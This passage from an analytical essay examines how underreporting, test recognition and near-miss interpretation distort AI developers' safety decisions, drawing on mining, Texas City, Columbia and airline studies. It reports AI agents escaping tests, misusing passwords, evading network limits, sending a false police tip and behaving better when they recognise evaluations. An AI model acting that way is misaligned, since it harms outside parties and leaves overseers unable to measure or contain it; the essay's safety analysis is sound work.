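s = (1/k)·ln(k·q·R·D/c)

which is lower than the right answer by ln(1/q)/k. With the baseline numbers (R = 4, k = 0.5, $10m lost per incident and $1m per unit of effort), a developer that finds one incident in five cuts its effort by 3.2 units, from 6.0 to 2.8. Incidents settle at 1 a year instead of 0.2.

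| Share of incidents known (q) | Units of effort (s) | Incidents a year that remain | Of these, known to the developer | Effort plus losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $8.0m |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | $8.6m |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | $12.8m |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | $21.4m |
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | $40.0m |

Every developer in the table knows of one incident every five years, as it expected when it chose its effort. Its records therefore seem to confirm its estimate, however wrong the estimate is. Missing half of all incidents costs a developer little, but the cost rises quickly as it misses more. The developer that finds one in five incidents would gain by paying up to $4.8m a year for complete detection, but its records don't show this.

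These costs are based on a $10m loss from every incident, including those the developer never hears about. It could lose money on those if, for example, a fault drives away customers who don't complain. If the loss comes from fines, lawsuits and bad publicity instead, an incident that outsiders never discover costs the developer nothing. Suppose the developer knows about all its incidents but only one in five becomes public. Its expected loss per incident is then q·D, or $2m, and the formula again gives 2.8 units of effort, because effort depends only on the product of R and D.

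The developer has made no mistake this time. Its effort and losses cost it $4.8m a year, compared with $8.0m if every incident became public, so secrecy saves it $3.2m. It would spend more on safety only if outsiders learned about more of its incidents.

If a developer finds only half of its incidents and only a fifth of those become public, it will behave as if q were 0.1. This assumes that outsiders learn of incidents only through the developer, which was not true of the Hugging Face breach.

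### Correcting for the missing share

A developer that knows its q can correct for missed incidents by dividing its count by q. If it found 2 incidents last year and knows that it finds one in five, its best guess is that 10 happened. This removes the bias, but the count of 2 could easily have been 1 or 4 by chance, and dividing by 0.2 makes that random error five times as large.

A standard calculation, the Gamma-Poisson update, shows how much uncertainty remains. It assumes that incidents happen independently at a steady yearly rate, so that the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution. A gamma distribution describes the developer's beliefs about the rate. It has two settings, a and b, and its mean is a/b. When the developer finds n incidents in T years, it adds n to a and q·T to b, so its new estimate is

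(a + n) / (b + q·T)

b is effectively the number of years of complete observation, so a year in which the developer finds a fifth of its incidents adds only 0.2.

Suppose the developer starts with a = 1 and b = 0.1, which represents a vague belief that there are about 10 incidents a year.

| What the developer has found | Estimated incidents a year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, because it hasn't looked | 10 | 0.3 to 37 |
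| 2 incidents in one year, with q = 0.2 | 10 | 2.1 to 24 |
| 10 incidents in one year, with q = 1 | 10 | 5.0 to 17 |
| 10 incidents in five years, with q = 0.2 | 10 | 5.0 to 17 |

Finding one in five incidents for five years provides as much information about the risk as finding every incident for one year. Taking five years to collect that information would be tolerable for a mine, but an AI developer replaces its models within months, so a five-year count would mix incidents from many different systems.

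A wider range changes how strongly a developer should react to the next incident, but not what it spends today, because in the baseline model it cares only about its average estimate. With q = 0.2, a third incident would raise the estimate from 10 to 13.3, and the formula would add about 0.6 units of effort. With complete records, an eleventh incident would raise the estimate only from 10 to 10.9 and add about 0.2 units. A developer that knows its detection is poor should therefore respond about three times as strongly to each incident it finds as one with complete records. If it instead treats its reports as complete, it will respond too weakly.

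All this requires knowing q. If q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, then 2 known incidents could mean anywhere from 5 to 20 actual incidents, and further years of counting won't narrow that range. A single figure for q can also mislead when detection varies by type of incident, as it did in the hospitals where staff reported every fall and almost no catheter problems.

Companies can learn more from a small count by recording how bad each incident could have been. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (Tewari and Paiva, 2022) proposes a method that scores both the actual and the potential injury from 0 (none) to 5 (several deaths). If a falling beam just misses a worker, the actual score is 0 but the potential score might be 4, for one death. Each level above 1 multiplies the assumed loss by ten, so one death counts as much as a thousand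 of the mildest injuries. The method also uses routine observations of safe and unsafe work, which are far more common than incidents.

Tewari and Paiva, who worked at ExxonMobil's research company, validated the method on simulated data. They then used real records from maintenance projects at a petrochemical plant to show that it could handle large amounts of data, which is a weaker test than showing that it predicts accidents. The method also requires someone to judge how bad each near miss could have been, and it leaves out risks from industrial processes and equipment on the grounds that safeguards usually deal with them.

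### A record with no incidents

If each test run has the same independent chance p of an incident, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

If the developer detects every incident, 1,000 runs with none recorded let it say with 95% confidence that incidents happen in no more than about 0.3% of runs. If it detects only a fraction q of incidents, and the true incident rate is p, each run produces a recorded incident with probability q·p. The upper bound after n runs with none recorded is then about 3/(q·n). With q = 0.2, the same 1,000 runs rule out only rates above about 1.5%. At that rate, a million runs in real use would produce about 15,000 incidents.

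Nobody would overlook a catastrophe, so q is close to 1 and underreporting is hardly a problem. But catastrophes are very rare. After T years without one, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is 3/T. The developer in the earlier example, which expected one disaster a century, would need 300 years without a disaster to show with that confidence that the rate was no higher. Five years without one rule out only rates above 0.6 a year, or more than one disaster every 20 months.

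A developer can run more tests in less time, but the bound applies only to situations like the ones tested. The developer learns little more about other tasks from a thousand runs of the same ten tasks than from a few runs of each. A disaster might also require a more capable model, a working password or a determined attacker. If the tests never combine these conditions, more clean runs will lower the calculated bound without providing any evidence about the situations in which a disaster could happen.

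People may still trust a system more after each uneventful day. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence supports. They suggest that severe failures may be too rare to correct this gap. Their account is a framework, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the statistics, since a user who has seen 100 good results in a row still can't rule out a failure rate of 3%.

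### Do small incidents predict large ones?

Because disasters are rare, a company might count smaller incidents instead. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since. The triangle became popular because people believed that the ratio is roughly fixed and that small and large accidents have the same causes. If both were true, a company could estimate its risk of a disaster from its near misses and reduce that risk by preventing them.

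Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio of 300 near misses to each major injury. Even if the ratio were exactly right, underreporting would hide it. A site that records all its major injuries but only a tenth of its near misses would show 30 near misses for each major injury, while one that records half its near misses would show 150.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested the idea on 27,446 American mines. For each year from 2000 to 2012, Yorio and Moore checked whether a mine's injuries and near misses predicted a death there the following year. Their data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. The table gives the factor by which each additional event multiplied the odds of a death.

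| One more of these in a year | Odds of a death next year | The same, allowing for hours worked and other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (may be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (may be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Most of the raw relationship came from exposure, since larger mines tend to have more incidents of every kind. Adjusting for size may remove too much of the relationship, however, because size also affects the number of minor incidents. A follow-up paper, *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), treats the two columns as upper and lower bounds. Near misses and disabling injuries predict deaths even at the lower bound.

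The results give little support to a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury, but this adds the effects together. Odds ratios multiply, so about 25 near misses would match one disabling injury using the raw figures, and about 16 using the adjusted ones. The pattern also depends on how researchers classify injuries. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total days of lost or restricted work, the data supported the triangle much more strongly. After allowing for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year of mines with none.

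Near misses and deaths in these mines had quite different causes. In the data Moore and colleagues present, roof falls made up 73% of near misses but 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, accounted for 0.4% of near misses but 29% of deaths. A mine that divided its safety budget in proportion to its near misses would spend most of it on roofs and almost nothing on powered haulage, the leading cause of death.

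Reporting rules probably explain much of this difference. American mines must report unplanned roof falls, fires, floods and failures of hoisting equipment even if nobody is hurt. The rules don't list a truck that nearly runs somebody over, so the true number of near misses involving vehicles could be large. Yorio and Moore acknowledge that underreporting may have affected their data. If the most dangerous mines hid more minor injuries than other mines did, the real link between small and large accidents would be stronger than the measured one.

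Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown amount. I think this goes a little further than their evidence. A badly run mine may have both more cut fingers and more deaths, so fewer cut fingers could be a sign of better management. But a programme that only handed out gloves would reduce cut fingers without preventing any deaths.

National figures raise a similar doubt. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, the rate of recordable injuries in American workplaces fell by 65% between 1993 and 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. The injury figure is a rate but the death figure is a count, which will rise as the workforce grows even if work is no more dangerous. Some of the fall in recorded injuries could also come from less complete recording. But such different trends would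 be hard to explain if deaths were a fixed fraction of injuries.

### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while faulty instruments showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited.

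Refineries distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and leaks. Texas City had a very low rate of personal injuries. After the accident, BP set up an independent panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). It noted that other companies also used injury rates in this way.

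Counts of more relevant events were rising. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found that incidents in which the refinery failed to contain its materials rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but didn't use it to manage the refinery. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above its level gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups. A computer stored these readings, but operators didn't report them and managers didn't review them.

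The official record of past incidents was incomplete too. BP had recorded five of the eight earlier incidents involving the vent system as environmental releases, and the other three were in none of its databases. It investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, so someone who relied on safety investigations would have missed the other six.

These errors affected spending decisions. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for a 25% budget cut in 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it restored. A senior BP safety executive said that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that an observed incident rate can drive safety decisions, in this case by discouraging action at a refinery that was becoming more dangerous.

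The CSB found that the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also used injury rates to set its priorities, focusing on sites where they were high and so giving less attention to rare disasters. The misleading rate therefore weakened both BP's reason to spend on safety and the outside pressure on it to do so.

Some people at the refinery understood the danger anyway, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site was likely to kill someone within 12 to 18 months, and that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

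Texas City suggests that small incidents are useful warnings when they could develop into a large one. An overfilled tower, unlike a twisted ankle, can lead to an explosion. But the right warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, and other refineries may have had rising leaks without ever exploding. Tewari and Paiva leave process risks out of their safety model because safeguards should take care of them. Texas City shows the danger of doing so, since several of the safeguards there had failed.

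For an AI developer, counting a model's rude answers may be as poor a way to judge the risk of a serious break-in as counting twisted ankles was to judge the risk of an explosion. Counting how often agents use passwords without permission or get around network restrictions is probably better, because a serious break-in could involve the same steps.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a steel tower, a language model may behave differently when it is being inspected. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model also behaves better when it recognises a test, the number of incidents in tests can fall while the hazard stays the same.

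Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, and its successor misbehaves in 2. The new model may be 80% safer. Or it may recognise 80% of the tests and behave well in those, while misbehaving in 1% of the other 200 runs. In that case, it would misbehave as often as the old model in real use, where there are no tests to recognise.

This differs from underreporting because the missing incidents never happened during the tests. If the developer read every transcript, it would find 2 incidents, which would be the correct count. Planted violations and random audits could show that its monitoring was perfect. The methods that help with a low q can't help here because the tests no longer resemble real use.

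If a model recognises 80% of tests, only 200 of 1,000 clean runs show how it would behave in real use, and the upper bound on the incident rate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. A developer that detects one incident in five has the same bound. If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, clean runs of that kind provide no bound, however many there are. Tests for catastrophic behaviour could be especially easy to recognise, since they often involve dramatic situations that ordinary users rarely create.

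Training can make the problem worse. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it causes fewer incidents in tests, some of the changes may make the model safer, while others may only make it better at recognising tests. Both kinds lower the count, so the developer may keep either without knowing which it is.

The size of this effect is unclear. Kasneci and Kasneci list "evaluation deception" among neglected risks and warn that good behaviour under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. They cite experiments in which models deceived people under controlled pressure, but they don't claim that deployed models are generally deceptive or estimate how often deception happens.

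Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during testing or training, so models don't behave well in every test. Recognizing a test could even make a model behave worse, because an agent may attack a target more readily if it believes the target is part of an exercise and not a real company. The test would then overstate the hazard.

If recognising a test mostly improves behaviour, incidents in tests are still good evidence of danger, but their absence is only weak evidence of safety. A developer could check for this effect by comparing tests with logs of real use on similar tasks. A higher incident rate in real use would suggest that the tests were too easy to recognise. But the comparison would need a separate estimate of q for each setting, because developers may monitor their tests more closely than their customers' work. Incidents missing from the customer logs could then hide the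 difference.

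## Is a near miss read as a warning or as a success?

A developer that has found and correctly counted an event must still decide what it means. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and reaches a stranger's server, but fails to get in because the password it happens to try expired the day before. One manager may conclude that the next agent could get in, and will probably want to spend more on safety. Another may conclude that escapes are harmless, since this one was, and may want to spend less.

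Most of the research on this question concerns near misses in which luck prevented the harm. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) excludes cases where somebody averted a crisis at the last minute. The false police tip of July 2026 wouldn't fit its definition very well either, because a spam filter stopped the message, as spam filters are meant to do. It is reasonable to take some comfort from a safeguard that worked, but less so from an expired password, because nobody can count on the next password being expired too.

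### The lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager, short of time, had skipped some checks. In one version of the story the mission succeeded, in another the spacecraft survived a fault by chance, and in the third the mission failed.

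Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed, even though the manager made the same decisions in every version. An organisation that judges its managers this way will reward people for cutting corners until it causes a failure, and it won't ask the lucky managers what went wrong.

A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it in weather that could damage its wheels. They all saw data on wheel failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. The paragraph was the only planned difference between the groups, so it probably caused the difference in their choices.

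Some evidence suggests that pilots have the same habit. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes research on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A pilot who takes off in bad weather and lands safely may remember taking off as a good decision.

These results cast some doubt on the claim that more known incidents lead to more safety spending. If managers treat near misses as successes, a developer that gets better at finding them could spend less on safety.

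### Felt risk and calculated risk

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If nobody knows how often storms damage a rover, several harmless storms are evidence that damage is rare, and someone applying Bayes' rule should lower their estimate of the risk.

Dillon and Tinsley doubted that this explanation accounted for their results. They distinguish the risk that people calculate (the probability they would state if asked) from the risk they feel. Participants who had read about near misses felt safer, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from quick associations and the estimate from deliberate reasoning. If so, a risk assessment can contain the right probability and still have little influence on the person who reads it.

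An escaped agent causes harm in two steps: it escapes, and then it does damage. A careful developer should treat a near miss, in which an agent escapes but does no damage, as evidence that escapes are more common than previously thought and also less harmful.

Suppose a developer has seen one escape in 100 runs and assumes that half of all escapes do harm. In the next 100 runs, three agents escape and none does any harm. The observed escape rate has risen from 1% to 2%, or four escapes in 200 runs. How far the developer should lower its estimate of the share of escapes that do harm depends on how much evidence was behind the 50%. If it was little more than a guess, worth about as much as having seen one harmful escape and one harmless one, the new estimate is one in five. If it came from ten escapes at other companies, five of them harmful, the new estimate is five in thirteen.

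| | Chance of an escape per run | Chance that an escape does harm | Chance of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three escapes | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| After, if the 50% was a guess | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| After, if the 50% came from ten escapes | 2% | 38% | 0.77% |

The same three near misses lower one developer's estimate of the danger by a fifth and raise the other's by about half, and neither developer has made an error. The developer that was guessing should still remember that three harmless escapes are a very small sample, and that agents able to do more damage may soon replace the ones that escaped.

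### Disasters that almost happened

How a near miss is described can change how people react to it. In an article on PreventionWeb, Dillon gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner may decide that the house is safe there, which Dillon calls a resilient near miss, or that only the trees saved it, which Dillon calls a vulnerable one.

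Tinsley and colleagues tested both readings in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, travellers considering a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig in the path of a storm. When people saw earlier near misses as disasters that did not occur, they underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. When they saw the near misses as disasters that almost happened, this effect weakened or reversed, and they took more precautions. The pattern held in all three settings and among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazard.

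An earlier paper by the same researchers suggests that telling people the odds doesn't stop near misses from making them less cautious. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who had read about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. A second study, on evacuation, varied the stated probability of damage, and near misses still had a strong effect.

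People sometimes treat a real near miss as a warning. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew devastated the area south of Miami but spared Lee County, on Florida's other coast. Hallstrom and Smith later found that homes in the county's flood zones lost 19% of their value relative to homes outside them, a result that Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite in their work on flood risk. Buyers had seen on the news what the storm did elsewhere, so they could easily picture the disaster that had almost happened to them.

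False alarms don't always make people careless either. Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of hurricane evacuations found that earlier unnecessary warnings had little effect on whether residents left. So *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the workplace health association AIHA, goes too far when it calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that near misses reassure people more than they alarm them. Near misses seem to usually reassure people when nothing draws attention to the luck involved.

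AI companies treat their own incidents both as warnings and as successes. When Anthropic played down the effects of the false police tip, it was describing harm that did not occur. It still changed its testing, so a company can play down an incident in public and act on it anyway. The public wording may matter more for outsiders, who have little other information for deciding how worried to be.

### Would safety staff do better?

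Most of these experiments asked individuals to make a choice about an imaginary situation, usually in a few minutes and with little to lose. A large AI developer has logs, written procedures and staff whose job is to look for problems. It can also require an investigation after every escape, regardless of how staff interpret it.

AIHA argues that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. Most other people see them as false alarms and come to think the precautions are unnecessary. If that is right, safety staff would correct the bias only where they have some control over the budget. Where they only advise, they would have to persuade managers who tend to see near misses as false alarms.

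Expertise may not protect people from this effect. NASA employees and contractors took part in the study of the lucky manager, and the 2011 research found the same effect in the general public and in professional risk experts, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*. But experts answering a questionnaire alone have no colleague to object and no procedure to follow, so these studies can't show how well a safety department works. Airlines' records of near misses and later accidents allow a more realistic test.

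Tinsley has since said that organisations fail to learn from near misses partly because of dysfunctional leadership and partly because of more basic psychology. Training might help with the psychology but would do little about leaders who don't want to hear bad news.

### Learning from rare losses

People often have too little experience with a danger to learn about it firsthand. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss resembles paying for a precaution, and it is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points.

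When participants read a description of the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Another group had to discover the odds by pressing buttons as often as they liked and seeing what came up, before making one choice that counted. Only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

The typical participant stopped after about 15 presses, or seven or eight for each option. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Fox and Hadar (2006) argue that such small samples explain most of the difference between the two groups. If so, people reason fairly normally about unrepresentative evidence. Underreporting makes the evidence even less representative. If participants noticed only half of the large losses, 70% of them would notice none in seven tries.

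This mechanism lowers precaution because most people who face a rare danger haven't experienced it yet. The description group's results also show why forecasts can be useful. A developer that reads an analysis of how a disaster might happen may take more care than one that relies on its own uneventful record.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a mechanism that works in the other direction, called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. They eventually find out if something is more dangerous than they thought, because they keep doing it, but they never find out if it is safer than they thought, because they stop.

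Suppose a company gains 10 when a new kind of test goes well, which happens 80% of the time, and loses 20 when it goes badly. The test is worth 4 on average. But if companies give it up after the first bad result, 89% of them will abandon it within ten attempts.

The hot stove effect makes people more careful, but only about whatever caused the harm, and only if someone noticed the harm. It can also deprive an AI developer of a source of information. Anthropic's suspension of some cybersecurity tests prevented more break-ins of the same kind, but until the tests restarted, Anthropic couldn't use them to check whether newer models behaved better.

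Together, the two mechanisms would make safety spending fluctuate more than the danger does. A developer would spend too little on a rare problem until it caused the developer harm, and might then avoid the activity altogether. Its spending would not track the incident rate in either period.

### The foam that hit Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry.

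NASA had known for two decades that the shuttle's external tank shed foam. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. On at least six flights before Columbia's last, foam had come off the left bipod ramp, the same part of the tank that shed the piece that hit Columbia. Those six shuttles all landed safely, and engineers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights.

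The last of the six was in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, when foam dented one of the booster rockets. Managers asked for an analysis but let the next shuttle fly without waiting for the results. They later moved the deadline to February, after Columbia was due home.

Six harmless losses were weak evidence of safety. If each had the same independent chance of destroying the shuttle, even a 39% chance would have produced six safe landings about one time in twenty. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, describes how a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one that had a single unusual failure, if engineers record only whether each launch passed or failed. Such a record would show all 87 shuttle missions between the loss of Challenger in 1986 and the loss of Columbia as passes.

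In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how this happens. She studied the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was causing damage to the seals that the design didn't allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to think it was tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Damage on the next flight then looked normal as long as it was no worse than before. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

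In Vaughan's account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's rules and neither hid nor ignored the damage. The warnings were hard to read because only some flights had damage, and because damage that turned up regularly came to seem routine. This suggests that better reporting may not be enough, since NASA detected these anomalies and discussed them at length, and the discussions helped make the anomalies acceptable.

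The Board saw the same pattern in the foam strikes. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. According to the Board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have wanted proof that it was safe. Normalisation doesn't fully explain the managers' decisions, because they were also under pressure to avoid delay. NASA had promised to finish a major part of the International Space Station by February 2004.

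NASA reacted to foam loss very differently after the Columbia accident. In October 2002, before the accident, NASA responded to a similar event with an analysis whose deadline could be moved. In July 2005, on the first flight after Columbia, a large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle. NASA grounded the fleet the next day, and no shuttle flew again for almost a year. The physical evidence was much the same both times, but by 2005 everyone at NASA knew that foam could destroy a shuttle.

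### Would a warning shot change anything?

People who worry about catastrophic AI have long disagreed about "warning shots", meaning incidents serious enough to alarm people but not bad enough to be irreversible. If warning shots lead people to act, the world can rely partly on learning from experience, but if people explain them away, most of the precautions have to come before the danger is obvious.

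Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was optimistic in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts. He expected AI to develop gradually enough for problems to appear first in weaker systems, and he expected researchers to notice them and correct the underlying fault instead of covering it up and carrying on. He thought developers had a strong reason to do so because a catastrophe would kill them too.

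Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the opposite in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). His main example is COVID-19, since if any event could have persuaded governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, a pandemic should have, whatever its origin, but they allowed the research to continue. One objection is that people still disagreed about whether research had anything to do with the pandemic. There is less room for such doubt when an AI agent breaks into a company, at least once investigators have identified the agent.

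Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developer to stop using it. Others at the company could say that the model was imitating science fiction or that the incident was a strange case nobody could reproduce, and they could point to the many times the model had behaved well. Withdrawing it would also be expensive and help competitors. Much the same arguments made foam strikes on the space shuttle seem acceptable.

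A public incident might also affect people by showing them that others are worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) draws on an experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke poured into a room while people filled in forms. The smoke was reported by 75% of those who were alone, but by only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm works partly because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no such signal for advanced AI. On this account, an incident that a developer keeps to itself loses some of its effect even inside the company, because worried employees can't tell how many others would agree with them.

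The incidents of 2026 don't fully match either side's prediction. OpenAI responded weakly to the warnings before the Hugging Face breach, as Shlegeris might have expected. But it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, which is hard to reconcile with the view that developers will explain away anything short of a catastrophe. Shah might say that OpenAI corrected the fault in September, when it cut off internet access during frontier training. Soares could reply that OpenAI had closed one route out and that its models might still want to leave.

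## Do companies become safer after accidents and near misses?

Only a long record of later incidents could show whether OpenAI corrected the fault in September 2026 or just closed one route out. AI developers don't have such records yet, but airlines do. American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures between 1957 and 1960 to 3.8 between 1981 and 1986, and most other large US carriers improved too. Aircraft and regulation also got better over those years, so the decline alone can't show that airlines learned from their accidents. Researchers have therefore asked more narrowly whether a company that has had more accidents than usual goes on to have fewer.

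### An airline's own accidents

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while incidents include many near misses. The study tested whether an airline's accidents and incidents over three years predicted its rate of them in the following year, after allowing for its size, age and profits, the severity of the earlier events, and the experience of the whole industry.

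Airlines with more past events improved, but only slightly. One more event in the previous year lowered the rate by 0.041 per 100,000 departures, about 1% of the average rate of 4.07. This result is barely statistically significant.

The variety of causes mattered more than the number of events. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, such as mechanical faults and pilot errors, and calculated

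variety = −Σ Pᵢ·ln(Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose accidents all have the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. The table compares the effects of a typical difference between airlines (one standard deviation) in each measure.

| What the airline had more of | Size of the difference | Change in events per 100,000 departures | As a share of the average rate |
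|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier events | 4.8 events | −0.20 | 5% |
| Variety of causes within each event | 0.23 | −0.88 | 22% |
| Variety of causes across its events | 1.99 | −1.66 | 41% |

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety helps. One of the airline's planes had an accident because the pilot took off without removing ice. Within a year, another plane lost oil from both engines because maintenance workers had forgotten to replace some covers. The cases seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that both the pilot and the workers had been hurrying to get a flight out on time. If both had been icing accidents, the airline might have just blamed the pilots.

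The effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of numbers, because an airline's accidents can have varied causes only if it has had several. When the study controls for variety, the effect of the number of events could be due to chance. The largest figure in the table, a fall of 1.66 events per 100,000 departures, can't apply to every airline, because the 12 biggest carriers averaged only 1.18.

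One check does support the idea that airlines learned something. When Haunschild and Sullivan left out accidents and incidents with causes that airlines can do little about, the effect of variety grew stronger, as we would expect if the improvement came from the airlines' own efforts.

Studies of other industries report similar learning. Baum and Dahlin's 2007 study of railways measured the cost of accidents per mile and found signs that companies with more past failures searched more widely for new ideas. Madsen and Desai's 2010 study of satellite launches found that the chance of success rose with the number of earlier failures. Madsen concluded in 2009 that American coal mining companies learn from disasters.

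### Learning in random data

The method behind several of these studies has a serious flaw, because it can show learning where none occurred. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts at a task with a constant 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. They then applied the usual method, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Past failures appeared to make later failures less likely, and the effect was statistically significant.

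We can see why by dividing the record into stretches that have the same number of earlier failures. Each stretch, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends with a failure. In one simulated record, the first failure came on the eleventh attempt, after ten successes. Within a stretch, a failure always comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so the method estimates that successes raise the risk of failure. But the overall failure rate stays flat as successes accumulate, so the method can fit the record only by estimating that earlier failures lower the risk.

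A second flaw makes the results look more certain than they are. The two counts drift over time instead of varying around a fixed average. Standard significance tests produce too many false positives on such data.

Bennett and Snyder also studied American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. About 1% of patients died within a day of surgery. Under the usual method, transplant centres appeared to learn from these deaths. But when Bennett and Snyder replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was twice as strong.

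They then tried counting only failures in the last few attempts, a method that finds no learning in random data. If anything, a patient's risk of dying within a day was higher when the previous patient had died, at about 1.9% compared with a normal 1.2%. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, made no clear difference.

This test could easily miss slow improvements. Transplants were about nine days apart on average, so ten transplants cover roughly three months. A hospital can change a checklist in that time, but it may need longer to hire staff or replace equipment. The records also don't identify the surgeons, so one surgeon might have learned from a death while a colleague performed the next operation.

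Fieldwork gives more reason to doubt that companies become safer after accidents and near misses. Bennett and Snyder cite Tucker and Edmondson, who studied hospital nurses and concluded that hospitals weren't learning from the problems their staff met every day. Edmondson also asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted treating 70% to 90% as blameworthy.

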